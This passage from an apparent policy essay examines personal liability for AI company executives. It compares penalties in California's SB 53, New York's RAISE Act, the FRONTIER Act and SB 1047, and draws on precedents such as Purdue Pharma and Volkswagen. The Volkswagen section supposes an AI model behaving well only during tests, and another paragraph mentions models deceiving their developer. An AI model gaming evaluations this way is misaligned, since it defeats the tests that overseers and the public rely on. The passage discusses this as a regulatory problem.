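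Executives who receive a light sentence can also face a ban. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers to a misdemeanour over the company's misleading marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. They received probation, but the government excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years, which made it very hard for them to work in the industry. In 2012 an appeal court accepted that the government could exclude them but ordered it to justify the length of the exclusion.

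A ban on leading companies may frighten founders more than a fine. When the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Elon Musk in September 2018 over a misleading tweet about Tesla, it asked a court to bar him from leading any public company. Two days later he agreed to pay $20 million and step down as chairman for three years, but remained chief executive. One settlement proves little, but it suggests he cared about keeping the job.

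A banned founder who keeps most of the votes can still choose a loyal successor. British law forbids a disqualified person from taking part in managing a company, even indirectly, but private conversations between the founder and the successor are hard to police.

### What AI safety laws now punish

No AI safety law that an American state has passed so far punishes an individual executive for endangering the public. The table compares the penalties in California's and New York's laws with those in three bills.

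| Law or bill | Who is liable | For what | Maximum penalty | Can an executive be punished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or breaking their own safety framework | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
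| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers | Breaking rules on transparency, reporting or outside checks | $1 million per violation per day | No |
| The same bill | Anyone bound by an emergency order | Breaking the order | $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, ten years in prison and $1 million | Yes |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers | Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | Not in the final version |
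| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Anyone | Building or possessing a forbidden system | 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies | Yes |

The state fines are too small to change the decision in the release example. Even if California were certain to catch the company, a $1 million fine would take only 0.05 per cent of the $2 billion gain. The chief executive's 2 per cent share of the fine would be $20,000, against a $40 million share of the gain. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, but the executive's $200,000 share of the higher fine would not have been a deterrent either.

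Lawmakers also narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident. The law is meant to catch problems early, but under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it on that ground. It might have had to if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe.

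#### The perjury clause in California's SB 1047

California came close to requiring a safety certificate. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have required a senior officer of each developer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying with the law. The bill would have expanded the crime of perjury, according to an official summary reproduced by LegiPlex. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

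The bill's perjury clause covered only statements the person knew to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. Critics wrongly warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their models. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, still replaced the clause with civil penalties in August 2024, arguing that these would deter lying well enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

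SB 1047's remaining penalties were much larger than those in SB 53. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the fine for a first violation could have reached $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists SB 53's lower cap among the changes that made the later law narrower. But SB 1047's largest fines would have applied only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

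#### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would usually last up to 45 days, while a final order would last 90 days and the Secretary could renew it. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for ten years.

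The offence is well defined because the executive will have received a document stating what the company must stop doing. The bill also appears to bar a defendant from arguing at trial that a final order was mistaken. Any challenge would have to go to a separate court in Washington first.

The civil penalties may also reach executives. An order binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer break it, so a chief executive who ignored one could personally owe up to $10 million a day. After a week, that would be $70 million, slightly more than the $67 million in the example. The company would owe $900 million for even 90 days of violations, less than half of what it gains by releasing early, so the personal penalties matter more here.

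Executives face very little liability under the bill before an order is issued. The chief executive who read the memo could release the product the next morning without committing a crime under it. The Secretary would first have to learn about the danger, perhaps from the quarterly risk summaries that large developers must submit. Hiding the memo from those summaries could be a crime under a different law, which sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly deceiving a federal agency about something important.

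The bill would also stop states from setting their own rules for AI developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. That would probably displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois safety law, and prevent a state from reviving the certificate that California dropped. States could still enforce general criminal laws such as manslaughter, most of which apply only after someone has died.

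### Rules, paperwork and inspectors

Executives can be penalised for breaking a safety rule only if the rule already exists. Mine safety laws existed long before the Upper Big Branch explosion, so prosecutors could charge Don Blankenship with conspiring to break them. No equivalent rules exist for a new kind of AI model, and an executive who takes a risk that no rule covers avoids this kind of penalty. A legislature can partly close the gap by requiring developers to report any serious risk they discover, since lawmakers can write that rule without predicting the risks. The legislature would still need a general offence, such as endangerment, for executives who report a risk honestly and then take it without a good reason.

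A penalty for breaking a rule can also lead companies to satisfy the rule without becoming safer. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while a test was running. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2017, an American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, to seven years in prison, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the fumes had killed anyone. The case shows that a conduct offence can lead to a serious sentence, but the threat of one did not stop the cheating. An AI model might learn to behave well only during tests even if no engineer intended it to, and an executive could then truthfully certify that a dangerous product had passed its tests.

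Certificates can also shift responsibility to subordinates. After Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives began collecting signed internal certificates from their subordinates before signing the official one. This can reveal problems, but it also gives the chief executive a defence and other people to blame. A legislature could limit this shift by making the chief executive certify specific facts that nobody else can confirm on their behalf, such as having read the final test results.

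The 30 per cent chance of punishment in the example depends on inspectors. If they caught only 1 per cent of violations, the necessary penalty would rise from $67 million to $2 billion, which is more than the executive owns. America has so many workplaces that the federal safety regulator would need more than a century to visit them all. Frontier AI is easier to inspect because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors permanently at each American nuclear plant, and a government could afford to do the same at every frontier developer.

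The FRONTIER Act relies instead on private verifiers for the largest developers. The verifiers would need a federal licence and would have to report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The developer would choose its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The verifier would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless victims could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A lenient verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, and the government might not discover the leniency until a model the verifier had approved caused a disaster.
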